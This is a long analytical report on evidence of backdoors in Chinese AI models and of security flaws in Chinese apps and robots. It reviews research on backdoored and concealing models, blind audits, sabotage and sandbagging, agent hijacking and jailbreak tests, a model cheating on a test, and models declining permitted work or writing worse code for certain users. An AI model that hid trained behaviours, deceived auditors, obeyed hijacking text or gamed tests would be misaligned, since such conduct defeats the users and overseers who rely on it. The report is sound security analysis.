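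The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted backdoor, so finding a working trigger in a Chinese model would not prove that anyone had put it there.

### Watching the model while it runs

Another approach is to detect the backdoor when its trigger appears in a prompt. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula for detecting bad behavior from these numbers. Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models with very little data. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction *d*. For a new prompt with activations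 *a*, the probe computes the product *a*·*d*, and a high value suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

Given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe scores the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time. It does this without any information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, Anthropic suspects that its way of inserting the backdoors made them unusually easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best scored 95.3%.

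The IARPA programme tested probes on 40 backdoored language models, this time building the probes from known examples of the trigger. For the typical backdoor, the best probe again ranked prompts correctly about 99% of the time. It did worse, averaging 86.5%, on backdoors whose training allowed the bad output to appear anywhere after the trigger, a delay that an attacker can choose.

False alarms are a problem here too. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges would produce 800 false alarms a day. Recognising a trigger also doesn't mean being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some internal features indicated the trigger's presence almost perfectly but did not control the switch, which depended partly on other features.

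### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to do something it shouldn't, and auditors try to work out what it is, which tests the auditors and their tools together. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, the largest such exercise covered here. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

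The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied text fragments for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internals did less well, so having the weights helped these auditors less than one might expect. Even the 58% is generous, because an attempt counted as a success if one of ten guesses was correct, and the investigator knew that every model contained a hidden behavior. Since the test included no clean models, it gives no false-alarm rate.

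The secret loyalty was harder to find. Lamerton and Roger tried five standard questioning techniques on their Qwen models, and none revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Knowing only what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty did not help. Screening the training data with another AI model worked better, but only the developer and anyone it shares the data with can do that.

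*Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that a high detection rate can be misleading on its own. When researchers directly questioned models they had trained to favour Ronald Reagan, a judge model flagged that "something is off" in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Neither direct questions nor an automated auditing program gave a reliable signal of backdoors that only appear under certain conditions.

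The audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) was more successful. A person working with an AI auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the three models to conceal anything, whereas a real attacker surely would. Five models are also too few to estimate a detection rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately do badly on tests, notes the same limitation in its own exercise, which had ten models and one team of auditors.

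### Backdoors in robot models

Researchers have since moved on to the vision-language-action models that control robots. *BadVLA* (May 2025) presented a backdoor attack on these models. *AttackVLA* (November 2025) describes a more ambitious one, in which the trigger makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker chose. This is much harder than making a robot fail, because almost any wrong movement counts as failure. The trigger combines something the robot's camera sees with something in its written instructions, and the training rewards normal performance when the trigger is absent. The researchers ran this attack in simulation and on physical robots. The physical trials matter because changes in lighting or camera position, which a simulation may leave out, could stop a robot from recognising a visual trigger.

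The trigger can also be an object. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which studies robot backdoors that an attacker can suppress as well as activate, cites one attack that uses physical objects and another that exploits the way some models plan several movements at once. An object is less convenient than a phrase on a web page because somebody has to put it where the robot will see it. An attacker could choose something common, such as a type of uniform, but it would then be more likely to turn up in testing.

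Robot makers who start from an open-weight model usually fine-tune it for their own arms, cameras and tasks, which might erase a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents a backdoor meant to survive this fine-tuning, so a robot maker cannot safely assume that its own training will remove one. But the Llama replication found that survival depended on small details of how the researchers had trained the model, so one method's success on some robots does not mean that backdoors usually survive.

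Robot makers also have fewer ways to check for backdoors. Microsoft has not tried its scanner on models that process images as well as text. Reese and colleagues found that a detection method built for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that adapting the method took their teams a lot of work.

### What a clean scan is worth

Together, the experiments make it very plausible that a developer could plant a backdoor in an open-weight model with few resources, and that a careful developer could get it past the scanners researchers have published. They cannot show that any developer has done so. In each experiment, the researchers knew which models had backdoors because they had planted the backdoors themselves or obtained the models from someone who had. The results therefore give detection rates, but not the chance that a model released by DeepSeek or Alibaba has a backdoor.

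How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand and which kinds the scanner can catch. In a hypothetical example, a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 4%, split evenly between simple trigger phrases and backdoors built to evade scanners. If a scanner catches 88% of the simple backdoors and none of the others, a clean result lowers the buyer's estimate to about 2.3%. Even a scanner that caught every simple backdoor would lower it only to about 2%. The experiments don't establish what the starting estimate should be, so an official who starts at 40% and an engineer who starts at 0.1% can accept every result described here and still disagree about whether to use the model.

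## Tests of the Chinese models themselves

No public test has found a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a Chinese model, but testers have found other faults. For example, some Chinese models seem to write less secure code when the prompt mentions the U.S. government or a subject that is sensitive in Beijing, and a backdoor aimed at an American agency could look much like that.

Most of the public results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the results come with some political messaging. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick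 declares that "American AI dominates". But the agency also publishes results favorable to Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Hijacking, harmful requests and political bias

Agent hijacking threatens models that act on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email and running commands. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. According to CAISI, a hijacked agent can, for example, steal the user's data or run malicious code. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. CAISI measures political bias by asking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has an official line and counting how often the answers repeat it.

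The table shows the findings on these points from each of its reports on a Chinese model up to July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in the Kimi K3 test.

| Published | Model | Hijacking | Harmful requests | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as U.S. frontier models to obey the attacker | Answered 94% when jailbroken, against 8% for U.S. models | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as U.S. models |
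| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No result | No result | Agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | No result | No result |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Resisted every publicly known attack tried | Refused most malicious hacking questions but none of ten attack-building tasks | No result |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No result | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | No result |

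NIST's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

For the victim, hijacking resembles a backdoor with a text trigger, because in both cases somebody puts words where the model will read them and the model then acts against its user. But hijacking doesn't require anyone to have tampered with the training, and an ordinary criminal can do it as easily as a Chinese intelligence officer. It is therefore a risk for a company choosing an agent even if the company trusts DeepSeek completely.

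At least one newer Chinese model resists hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best on each model in each situation. None worked on GLM-5.2. They then ran software that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test used only one malicious task, so it gives a rough ranking at best. Still, the results suggest that being easy to hijack is a fault of particular models and not of Chinese models in general.

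The comparison also puts the Chinese models at a disadvantage. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer safeguards on, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models without such safeguards because the downloaded weights don't include them, though a company that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own filters. The results show what a buyer can expect from an unprotected download, but they don't show that Chinese weights are worse than American weights.

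A model's readiness to answer harmful requests usually matters more to the public than to a firm using it, since a firm that summarises invoices with GLM-5.2 isn't harmed if another copy helps a stranger write malware. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking questions CAISI gave it, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused less often when a task did not look malicious, and refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of Google's Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. These refusal rates are a best case, because the model's weights are open and anyone who has them can alter them to remove the refusals.

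Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, did badly in two private tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. That is a risk to anyone who gives GLM-5.3 a task, but a different one from a backdoor.

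CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias with a larger set of questions than it had used for the DeepSeek models, and it warns against comparing the two sets of scores. On the larger set, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, much less censored in English, and hardly censored in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tests the model only in English will miss most of the censorship that its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter.

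### Skill at hacking

The government's newer tests mostly measure how much a model could help a hacker. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3 was asked to build attacks using 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41.

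The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

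A buyer can learn very little from this assessment about whether Kimi K3 is safe to use as an assistant, because it has no results on hijacking, censorship or hidden behaviour. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, although CAISI did compare GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models, including a DeepSeek V4 model and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of publications, and its September 2026 assessment also concerns hacking. Fasano and colleagues quote the assessment's finding that GLM-5.3 was "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model.

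### Weaker code for some users

Earlier tests of DeepSeek's models had tried to get them to produce drug recipes or recite propaganda. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in late 2025 by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with more security flaws on average when the prompts mentioned subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. A programmer could easily miss this, because a single insecure program looks like an ordinary mistake and the pattern shows up only over many requests.

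CrowdStrike describes the effect as a bias in R1. It warns that similar biases could affect any language model, especially one trained to follow an ideology.

In June 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to American defence and national security agencies, published *What's in America's Code?*, a broader study of four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company ran more than 2,800 trials, which produced about 460,000 lines of code. In the best-known comparison, it asked each model to build a console for managing an organisation's user accounts, once with no client specified and once for a U.S. government agency.

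When the prompt mentioned the government, the vulnerability score of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The score rose by 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and by 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, did not change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

Booz Allen also concludes that Chinese models write less secure code in general. Kimi K2.5 is again an exception. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that it had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. Booz Allen was less careful in its press release than in its report. The release says that three of the four Chinese models write "significantly more vulnerable code" for the government, but one of those three is DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose figure was 5%.

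Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises its own tools for testing AI models, and in the study it recommends that the government ban untrusted models and build up its ability to evaluate foreign ones. This is a good reason to check how much data supports the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, a gap Booz Allen attributes to refusals. The study used 27 different descriptions of the user, so if the scored runs were spread evenly, each model would have seven or eight for each description, and these would have to cover several tasks. Booz Allen did repeat key tests up to 15 times. Leaving out refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refused the more sensitive government requests but none of the neutral ones,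 the two sets of programs would no longer be comparable.

### What a rise of 130% means

A rise of 130% means that Qwen3-Coder's score for the government was 2.3 times its score for a neutral user:

government score = 2.3 × neutral score

How serious that is depends on the neutral score. Booz Allen shows the neutral scores in a chart with a scale from 0 to 3.5 but does not give their values or explain what one point represents.

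If one point means one flaw per program and Qwen3-Coder's neutral score was 0.2, the government's score would be 0.46, or 26 extra flaws in every 100 programs. These would be a nuisance, but a decent security review might catch them. If the neutral score was 3, the government's score would be 6.9, or 390 extra flaws in every 100 programs. The model would then be useless for serious work, but three flaws per program would already make it useless to every other customer.

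If the score instead measured the share of programs with a flaw, a 130% rise could take it from 2% to 4.6% or from 40% to 92%. The share could not start above about 43%, because the result would then exceed 100%.

The percentages allow a rough comparison with Claude, whose government score was 0.82 times its neutral score. If the two models had the same neutral score, Qwen3-Coder's code for the government was 2.8 times as vulnerable as Claude's. Qwen3-Coder's government code would have been less vulnerable only if its neutral score was less than about 36% of Claude's, which is unlikely given Booz Allen's conclusion about Chinese models. So a government office has reason to prefer Claude to Qwen3-Coder for this kind of task, whatever caused the rise. It has less reason to prefer Claude to Kimi K2.5, which started with a lower score and did not get worse.

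### What could explain the difference

The difference could be due to chance, but Booz Allen gives no counts, confidence intervals or significance tests that would show how likely that is. Suppose Qwen3-Coder made three flaws in 15 neutral programs and seven in 15 government programs. That is a rise of 133%, but if the prompt made no difference, ten flaws would still split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. If the counts were 30 and 69, the rise would be 130%, but chance would produce such a split less than one time in a thousand. Both calculations assume that flaws occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster in bad programs, which makes large differences more likely to arise by chance.

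DeepSeek's 5% rise could easily be due to chance. If 20% of the programs that DeepSeek V4-Pro writes for neutral users had a serious flaw, a 5% rise would bring that share to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need roughly 25,000 programs of each kind. Detecting a 130% rise, from 20% to 46%, would take only about 50 of each.

If Qwen3-Coder's rise is real, it may have little to do with the United States. Language models often respond to small changes in a prompt, and Claude's score changed by 18% in the same test. Mentioning a government agency might lead a model to write a longer program with more features, which leaves more room for mistakes. A tester could check this by comparing the American agency with other users. Booz Allen probably already has the data to do so, since its 27 descriptions include a Chinese government agency, a football fan club,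 a hobby photographer and a local restaurant, but it gives a figure for the change in vulnerability only for the U.S. government. If Qwen3-Coder's code for the restaurant was just as bad, the finding would lose most of its political meaning.

It is also unclear how much the prompts differed. Booz Allen used some short descriptions, such as "for a United States federal agency", and some longer ones. The longer American one describes an engineer at a defence contractor who must meet military security standards and takes pride in secure code. The longer neutral one does not mention security. The published example suggests that the 130% figure comes from the short version, but Booz Allen labels the chart "persona", a word it also uses for the longer versions. If it used the long version, Claude may have written safer code because it was prompted to, and Qwen3-Coder's result would be stranger,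 because its code got worse with the same prompt. The study also included only one American model, so it is unclear whether Claude's improvement is typical of American models, and a cheap one might have behaved like Qwen3-Coder.

Censorship training explains CrowdStrike's result better than it explains the 130%. A model that has learned to avoid certain subjects may do worse work when one comes up, even if the request is harmless. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Booz Allen recorded examples where this reasoning showed a conflict between the request and the model's training. Asked to build a web application for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, DeepSeek V4-Pro mentioned the ban in its reasoning and concluded that it was better to decline. MiniMax M2.5, asked for missile-related code, noted that its rules prohibited military work and then wrote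 the code anyway. The code was buggier than usual and relied on six software components that did not exist. The rule it cited applies to military work in general, so a French or Chinese defence ministry might have received equally bad code.

Booz Allen's refusal tests also show the influence of Chinese political rules. Booz Allen gave the models pairs of similar requests from American agencies, one involving China and one involving Russia. One pair asked for tools to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and Cozy Bear, a Russian one. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version and carried out the Russia version "in all cases". This is inconsistent with its own chart, where no model's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks exceeds 80%. A model that often refuses to help detect Chinese hackers is still a poor choice for an agency that has to defend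 against them, and the agency would quickly notice the refusals.

But a console for managing user accounts at a federal agency doesn't involve any forbidden subject. Censorship training could explain the 130% only if the caution it teaches about dissidents and separatists also affected ordinary work for the American government. That is possible, but neither study shows that it happens.

A planted trigger would explain why the change is one that would suit Chinese intelligence, but it fits the other details less well. Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty appeared in most of the conversations it was meant for and almost never in others, whereas Booz Allen describes its finding as a change in average behaviour across many uses. "United States federal agency" would also be a careless choice of trigger, because it is one of the first phrases a suspicious tester would try. And the size of the effect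 varied from 130% to nothing across four Chinese developers, which is hard to reconcile with an order from Beijing to all of them. None of this rules out a deliberate backdoor in Qwen3-Coder alone. A clever saboteur might well prefer a small increase in ordinary-looking mistakes, because people would blame it on something else.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Booz Allen experiment. Booz Allen calls its results consistent with other studies, but CrowdStrike's study tested an older DeepSeek model on politically sensitive subjects, so it is not a replication. In Booz Allen's own test, the newer DeepSeek model barely reacted to the U.S. government.

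A proper replication would be cheap, because Qwen3-Coder's weights are public. A team could ask the model for a few hundred programs each for an American agency, a Chinese agency, a French agency and a restaurant, and have reviewers score them without knowing which client each was for. It could then train the censorship out of a copy of the model, as the researchers in Semafor's account did with other Chinese models, and repeat the test. If the American agency's code improved to match the restaurant's, censorship training would be the likely cause. If only the American agency still got worse code, it would be much more reasonable to suspect a planted trigger.

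### Whether anyone has found a backdoor

Booz Allen says it did not see the models insert backdoors into code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. A backdoor in code could be, for example, a secret password in a login page. Not finding such code does not rule out a backdoor in the model itself, which could instead produce ordinary mistakes when its trigger appears. Booz Allen did find an unexplained difference in one model, which is the closest any of these tests comes to evidence of a deliberate backdoor.

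According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the U.S. government agency's duties include assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. CAISSI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so it could use the scanners and probes that researchers have developed. But its assessment of GLM-5.2, the most detailed of the recent ones, covers capability, hijacking and safeguards and describes no search for backdoor triggers. The agency also works with the intelligence community, which may have searched for backdoors without publishing the results.

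Few public tests have looked for a backdoor in Chinese models, so the lack of a public finding is weak evidence that they have none. That evidence also covers only the weights that the developers publish. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Zhipu's own API, where the company controls which version a customer gets, and warns that results there could differ.

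## Flaws found in Chinese apps and robots

Researchers have found much firmer evidence of security problems in Chinese internet-connected products than in the weights of Chinese models. DeepSeek left a database of users' chats open to the public, and its iPhone app sent some data without encryption. A robot dog from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells cheap robots mainly to universities and developers, contained a remote-access backdoor.

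### DeepSeek's database, app and website

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz needed only minutes to find it. The database held users' chat histories and internal data, and a visitor could take full control of it. Wiz did not establish that anyone else had read the chats. The lapse was serious, but it gave the Chinese state no special advantage, since criminals anywhere could have exploited it too.

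NowSecure, a Chicago firm that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones. NowSecure (2025) found that the app sent registration and device details, such as the phone's language and operating system, without encryption, so anyone with access to a network along the way could read or change them. Apple's software normally blocks unencrypted traffic, but DeepSeek had switched that protection off for the whole app. The app also encrypted a user ID with an outdated cipher and a key written into the app. NowSecure recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the phone, though a thief would usually need the unlocked phone to get them.

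NowSecure's summary is more alarming than its technical details. In the summary, NowSecure warns that the flaws could expose users' prompts. But the unencrypted requests it documents went to a service that profiles devices, and it accepts that no single item in them is highly risky. Its list of the addresses the app contacted shows encrypted connections to DeepSeek's chat service. OECD's *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless includes chats in the unencrypted data. Encryption doesn't hide chats from DeepSeek, which receives and stores them in China.

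The DeepSeek app also sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was simply using a ByteDance cloud service or sharing data with ByteDance more widely. One Volcengine address led to a computer in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network, so a server's location is weak evidence of who can read the data on it.

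The China Mobile code was in the login page of DeepSeek's website. Feroot, a Canadian web-security firm, unscrambled a script there and found links to the systems that China Mobile uses to verify people's identities. The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check these links, and they confirmed them (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, and they did not examine the mobile app.

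Reardon thought the code probably runs only for some users or login methods. That would fit an ordinary feature for Chinese customers who log in with their phone numbers, although nobody has confirmed this purpose. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it hard to believe that the code was there by accident. He is probably right, but DeepSeek could have deliberately added a login option without meaning to spy on Americans. *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025) claims only that the code "could potentially" send login information. The headline of Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile* omits the "could", though it attributes the claim to a report.

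### The tunnel in the Go1 robot dog

Unitree released the Go1 in 2021, and versions sold for $2,500 to $8,500. Two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that it came with CloudSail, a remote-access program from another Chinese company, Zhexi. Unitree's documentation did not mention the program.

Most home and office networks block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside. CloudSail gets past this by having the robot connect first. The program started whenever the robot did and joined the CloudSail network if it found an internet connection. Anyone with the right API key, a kind of password for programs, could then open a tunnel to the robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official vulnerability notice, describes this as an undocumented backdoor for the manufacturer and anyone else with the key.

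Makris and Finisterre obtained a working key that let them list the connected robots and watch live video from their cameras without logging in. If the owner hadn't changed the default username ("pi") and password ("123"), an intruder could also take over the robot's computer and use it to attack other machines on the owner's network. The Chinese state could presumably have gotten the same access by asking Unitree for the key.

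The researchers counted 1,919 robots that had connected to the service, but SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that only two were still active. An intruder could therefore have reached very few of them at that time. According to CyberInsider, most connections came from Chinese addresses and others from universities including MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Makris and Finisterre did not establish whether anyone had misused the tunnel.

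The researchers raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. They published the details in March 2025, a day before they emailed the company. Unitree replaced the key within days and says it shut the service down on March 29.

In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree argues that the tunnel was a vulnerability and not a backdoor, because the company neither hid the program nor meant any harm. It says the service let customers control their robots remotely, owners could see the files in an ordinary folder, and the Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it. It blames hackers for illegally obtaining a key that Zhexi managed, and says later models never used CloudSail. But few owners would search a robot's folders for a program they had never heard of. Whatever Unitree intended, the tunnel was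 a remote-access backdoor because it gave outsiders an undocumented way to reach the device.

### Bluetooth flaws in newer robots

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners connect the robots to Wi-Fi by sending them the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted these messages, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had already published. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an attacker only had to encrypt the word "unitree" with those keys to be accepted as the owner. The attacker could then send a command in place of the Wi-Fi name or password, and the robot would run it with full privileges. An infected robot could infect others nearby in the same way.

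To use this flaw, an attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, about 30 metres, or have an infected robot within that range. That makes it less useful to a distant intelligence service than the Go1 tunnel, and it gives Beijing no advantage over anyone else nearby. A different flaw, in Unitree's cloud service, had no range limit. In a 2025 talk listed by CCC, a German hackers' association, three researchers described using it to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

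Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they disclosed the flaw publicly, Unitree said that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reported that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch.

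Unitree handled the next report better. In 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over a G1 from within Bluetooth range. One flaw was in Unitree's cloud service, which would decrypt a robot's secret key for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned it. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree fixed this flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix, and in late August The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that repaired them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

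### What the G1 transmits

Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, examined the data that a G1 sends out. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes a ten-minute recording of this traffic. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent outside servers a report of about 4.5 kilobytes covering its battery, body position, the force and temperature of each joint, running programs, and memory and processor use. It maintained connections to two servers and reconnected within seconds if a connection failed. The full audit, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), adds that users had no way to opt out.

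The researchers found audio, video and laser-scan data moving between programs inside the G1, where anyone on the same local network could intercept it, and software for streaming video to a cloud service. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that their inspection was too limited to confirm that the robot was using these channels for surveillance. The abstract of the full audit is worded less carefully and lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits. Many people took the audit to show that the robot sends sound and video to China. ZME Science, for example, reported that it streams its microphone and camera feeds.

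The numbers don't settle the matter either. At 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds, the status reports add up to about 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for continuous sound or video. But the researchers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to the main server. At that rate the robot would send

1.03 million bits × 300 ÷ 8 ≈ 39 million bytes

every 300 seconds, more than 8,000 times the size of a status report. That would be enough for compressed video. The higher figure could be a brief peak, an error or traffic that the researchers did not decode, and they do not explain the difference. A longer recording that accounted for all the traffic would resolve this.

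The researchers call the servers "Chinese infrastructure". Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports Unitree's reply that a robot sends nothing unless its owner connects it to the internet, and that a connected robot may send its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Both could be right, because a Chinese company can control a server in Singapore. Battery and joint readings also fit the phrase "health status" fairly well. The clearer complaint is that the robot did not tell its owner about the reports or let the owner refuse them.

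*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU, points out that the direct evidence comes mainly from these two papers, and that nobody has repeated the work at scale across different firmware versions. Alias Robotics also sells AI security tools, which both papers recommend as a defence. Anyone with a G1 and a network monitor could check the basic finding, though, and the institute advises buyers to do so before they deploy the robot.

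### Intent or carelessness

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the Go1 tunnel "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". But Makris, who found the tunnel, told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or was guilty of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming" (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

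Unitree clearly installed the tunnel deliberately, but its purpose is disputed. The researchers found a Chinese website with an unfinished payment page for the service and the remains of an older tunnel program, which suggest a commercial feature that Unitree never finished. A paid feature for Chinese customers would not explain why robots worldwide joined the network automatically. Careless engineering could explain that, and it would also explain the password "123". A spy agency would normally want access that only it could use, but anyone who found the key could use this tunnel.

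The other flaws look even more like carelessness. DeepSeek's app and Unitree's Bluetooth system both relied on keys built into the product, a basic mistake that two unrelated companies could easily make. Andrew Hoog, NowSecure's co-founder, told reporters that DeepSeek had neglected fundamental practices "either intentionally or unintentionally". A saboteur might prefer flaws that look like mistakes, so these could still be deliberate. But nobody has produced evidence of intent beyond the flaws themselves, and careless companies often produce flaws like these.

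Robots from other countries have similar problems. Mayoral-Vilches writes that robot makers often ship insecure products and leave known flaws open for years on average, and that researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots by 2020. He cites a 2017 study by Davide Quarta and colleagues that found backdoors in the firmware of industrial robot controllers. The robot they studied came from ABB, a Swiss company.

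It is harder to say whether Chinese robots are worse than others. Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of flaws found partly reflects how many people have looked for them. Mayoral-Vilches gives the G1's security a grade of B, and he and his colleagues call it the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. But when they compare the G1 with the industry average, they credit it with having no built-in secret keys, although the same paper describes several, so the comparison deserves little weight. On phone apps, NowSecure says DeepSeek is "not unique". None of these researchers ran the same tests on a Chinese product and an American one.

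A careless flaw can still matter more when the maker is Chinese, because a 2021 rule requires makers to report vulnerabilities to the Chinese authorities. The rule would have required Unitree to report the Bluetooth flaw after Makris and Finisterre described it in May 2025. Customers did not learn of it until September. It is not publicly known whether Unitree filed a report, and there is no public sign that the state used the flaw, but the rule could have given Chinese intelligence several months' head start.

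### Why downloaded weights are a separate question

These flaws are in apps, websites, firmware and cloud services. They justify caution about connected products, but they are not direct evidence of hidden behaviour in a model's weights. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them with its own software does not get the iPhone app, the login page or the database. NowSecure urges organisations to remove the app and suggests that they run the open model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

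Officials often blur the distinction between DeepSeek's app and its model. After the China Mobile report, Representative Darin LaHood helped introduce a bill against DeepSeek and said that its "generative AI program" acquires Americans' data and stores it for the Chinese Communist Party, according to Fortune (2025). That worry is reasonable for the app, but not for a copy of the model on an American company's server. The OECD entry treats the app's weak encryption and the model's susceptibility to jailbreaks as one defect. The 2026 order that removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies also cites the iPhone findings.

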